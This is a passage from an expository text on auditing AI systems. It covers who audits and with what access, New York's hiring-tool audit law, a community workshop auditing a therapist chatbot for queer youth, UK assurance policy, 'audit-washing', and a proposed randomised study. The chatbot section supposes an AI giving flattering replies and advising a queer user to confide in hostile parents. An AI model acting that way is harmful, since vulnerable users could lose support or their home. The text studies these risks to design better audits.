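Comparisons of auditors are confusing because people use "internal" and "external" differently. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count an auditor as internal if it has a contract with the company it audits, which makes New York's "independent auditors" internal. Lam and colleagues call the same arrangement external if it has strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. The contract matters under either name because it gives the auditor access and lets the company replace an auditor it dislikes.

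| Who audits | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit team | Usually the widest, including code, data and staff | Weak, because the company employs the auditors | Knows the system well, but may not know how it affects people |
| An outside firm that the company pays | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, because the company can choose a more lenient firm | Often technical, but with no agreed qualification |
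| A regulator or public auditor | Potentially wide, if the law lets it demand records | Strong towards the company, but dependent on budgets and politics | Varies greatly |
| Researchers and journalists without a contract | Often limited to public information | Strong, though companies may retaliate | Often strong on methods |
| The affected community | Usually little | Strong, if the company does not choose the participants | Knows how harm happens, but may lack training in audits |

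Access is of little use without expertise. The commissioner of New York's department can issue subpoenas, but the department's staff missed problems in documents that employers had already published. State auditors found more problems when they reviewed the same 32 companies, so a lack of access was not the main obstacle.

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed work by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They concluded that only some audits led to accountability, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. Their academic sample is now dated, and it left out general journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the health-spending algorithm. That study shows that outsiders can sometimes get a company to act, since the manufacturer confirmed the problem and tested a new target with the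 researchers.

### A community audit of a therapist chatbot

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer people with backgrounds in AI examined four kinds of system. Four participants examined a chatbot trained on therapists' transcripts and marketed to queer youth. They had 30 minutes to look for harms in what the chatbot says, the behaviour it enables, the relationships it affects and the terms users must accept.

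The group worried that the transcripts would reflect a narrow range of therapists and a history of treating queer identities as illnesses. A young person who had left therapy because of such attitudes could meet them again in the chatbot. The group also feared that users would accept flattering replies instead of professional help, and would have little recourse if their disclosures were misused. But they recognised that a chatbot might do more good than harm for someone who has no supportive therapist nearby or would be in danger if they saw one.

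This audit provides no evidence that any actual chatbot does these things, because the group examined a type of system rather than a specific product. The organisers collected no demographic information, so it is unclear whether any participant was close in age to the intended users. They also gave every group the same worksheet, which may explain why the groups reached similar conclusions. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they had no technical audit for comparison, so they cannot show that the workshop found harms such an audit would miss.

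It is useful for suggesting what to test. A chatbot might advise a distressed 19-year-old to confide in family, which would count as good support under many rubrics. If the user is queer and their parents are hostile to queer people, the user could lose their home by following that advice. An auditor can turn this case into a profile for a simulated user and have clinicians and community members judge the chatbot's replies. Community members should also see the results and have a say in whether the provider has fixed the problem.

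### Building an auditing profession

The UK government has treated outside assurance as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the wider assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of this market. The roadmap sets out actions to support them and explores ways to improve their work.

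The government that published the roadmap has since left office, and the official website now labels the roadmap as that government's policy. The roadmap's economic figures also don't measure the quality of audits. A larger market could give companies more choice of competent auditors, or more chances to find a lenient one. An auditing profession would need qualifications that an auditor can lose, rules on who may pay for what, and someone to recheck a sample of audits.

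Demand may grow before such rules exist. Six US AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

### Do audits protect people or only reassure them?

Critics argue that audits make AI systems look legitimate without protecting anyone, a practice known as "audit-washing". One example comes from New York, where a vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. A rejected applicant who reads such a statement may see no point in complaining. The researchers who studied North Carolina's AI rules had a similar worry about public inventories.

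Defenders of the law can reply that outsiders discovered the missing data and pooled results only because the law made employers publish their audits. Without it, applicants would have faced the same tools with less information. The Comptroller's review also led the city to promise better procedures. This is a good argument for publication, but publication helps only if somebody has the time to check the reports and the power to act on them. Even a public auditor may wait years for results. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, reports that by August 2026 New York City had only partially implemented the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the government's own use of AI.

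New York's published audits are not enough to show whether the law has made hiring tools fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a tool had changed or only its applicants. Some new reports had also replaced the old ones at the same web address.

A randomised study could provide better evidence. Suppose a city has 400 employers that use hiring tools and picks 200 at random for an audit, with published findings and a duty to fix faults. Before the audits and a year later, researchers send all 400 employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as graduation year. They record how often the two applications get different results, and how many real applicants ask for a review.

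The audits would be protecting applicants if the rate of different results fell from 12% to 5% among audited employers but only to 11% among the rest. The critics would be right if the rate fell to 11% in both groups while requests for review halved among audited employers, because the audits would have discouraged challenges without making the tools fairer.

The same study could test whether it matters who chooses the auditor. The city would assign auditors to 100 of the audited employers and let the other 100 choose their own. The researchers would already know from the paired applications which tools had faults, so they could count how many of those faults each group of auditors reported. If assigned auditors reported 80% of the faults and employer-chosen auditors reported 50%, the city would have strong grounds for taking the choice away from employers.
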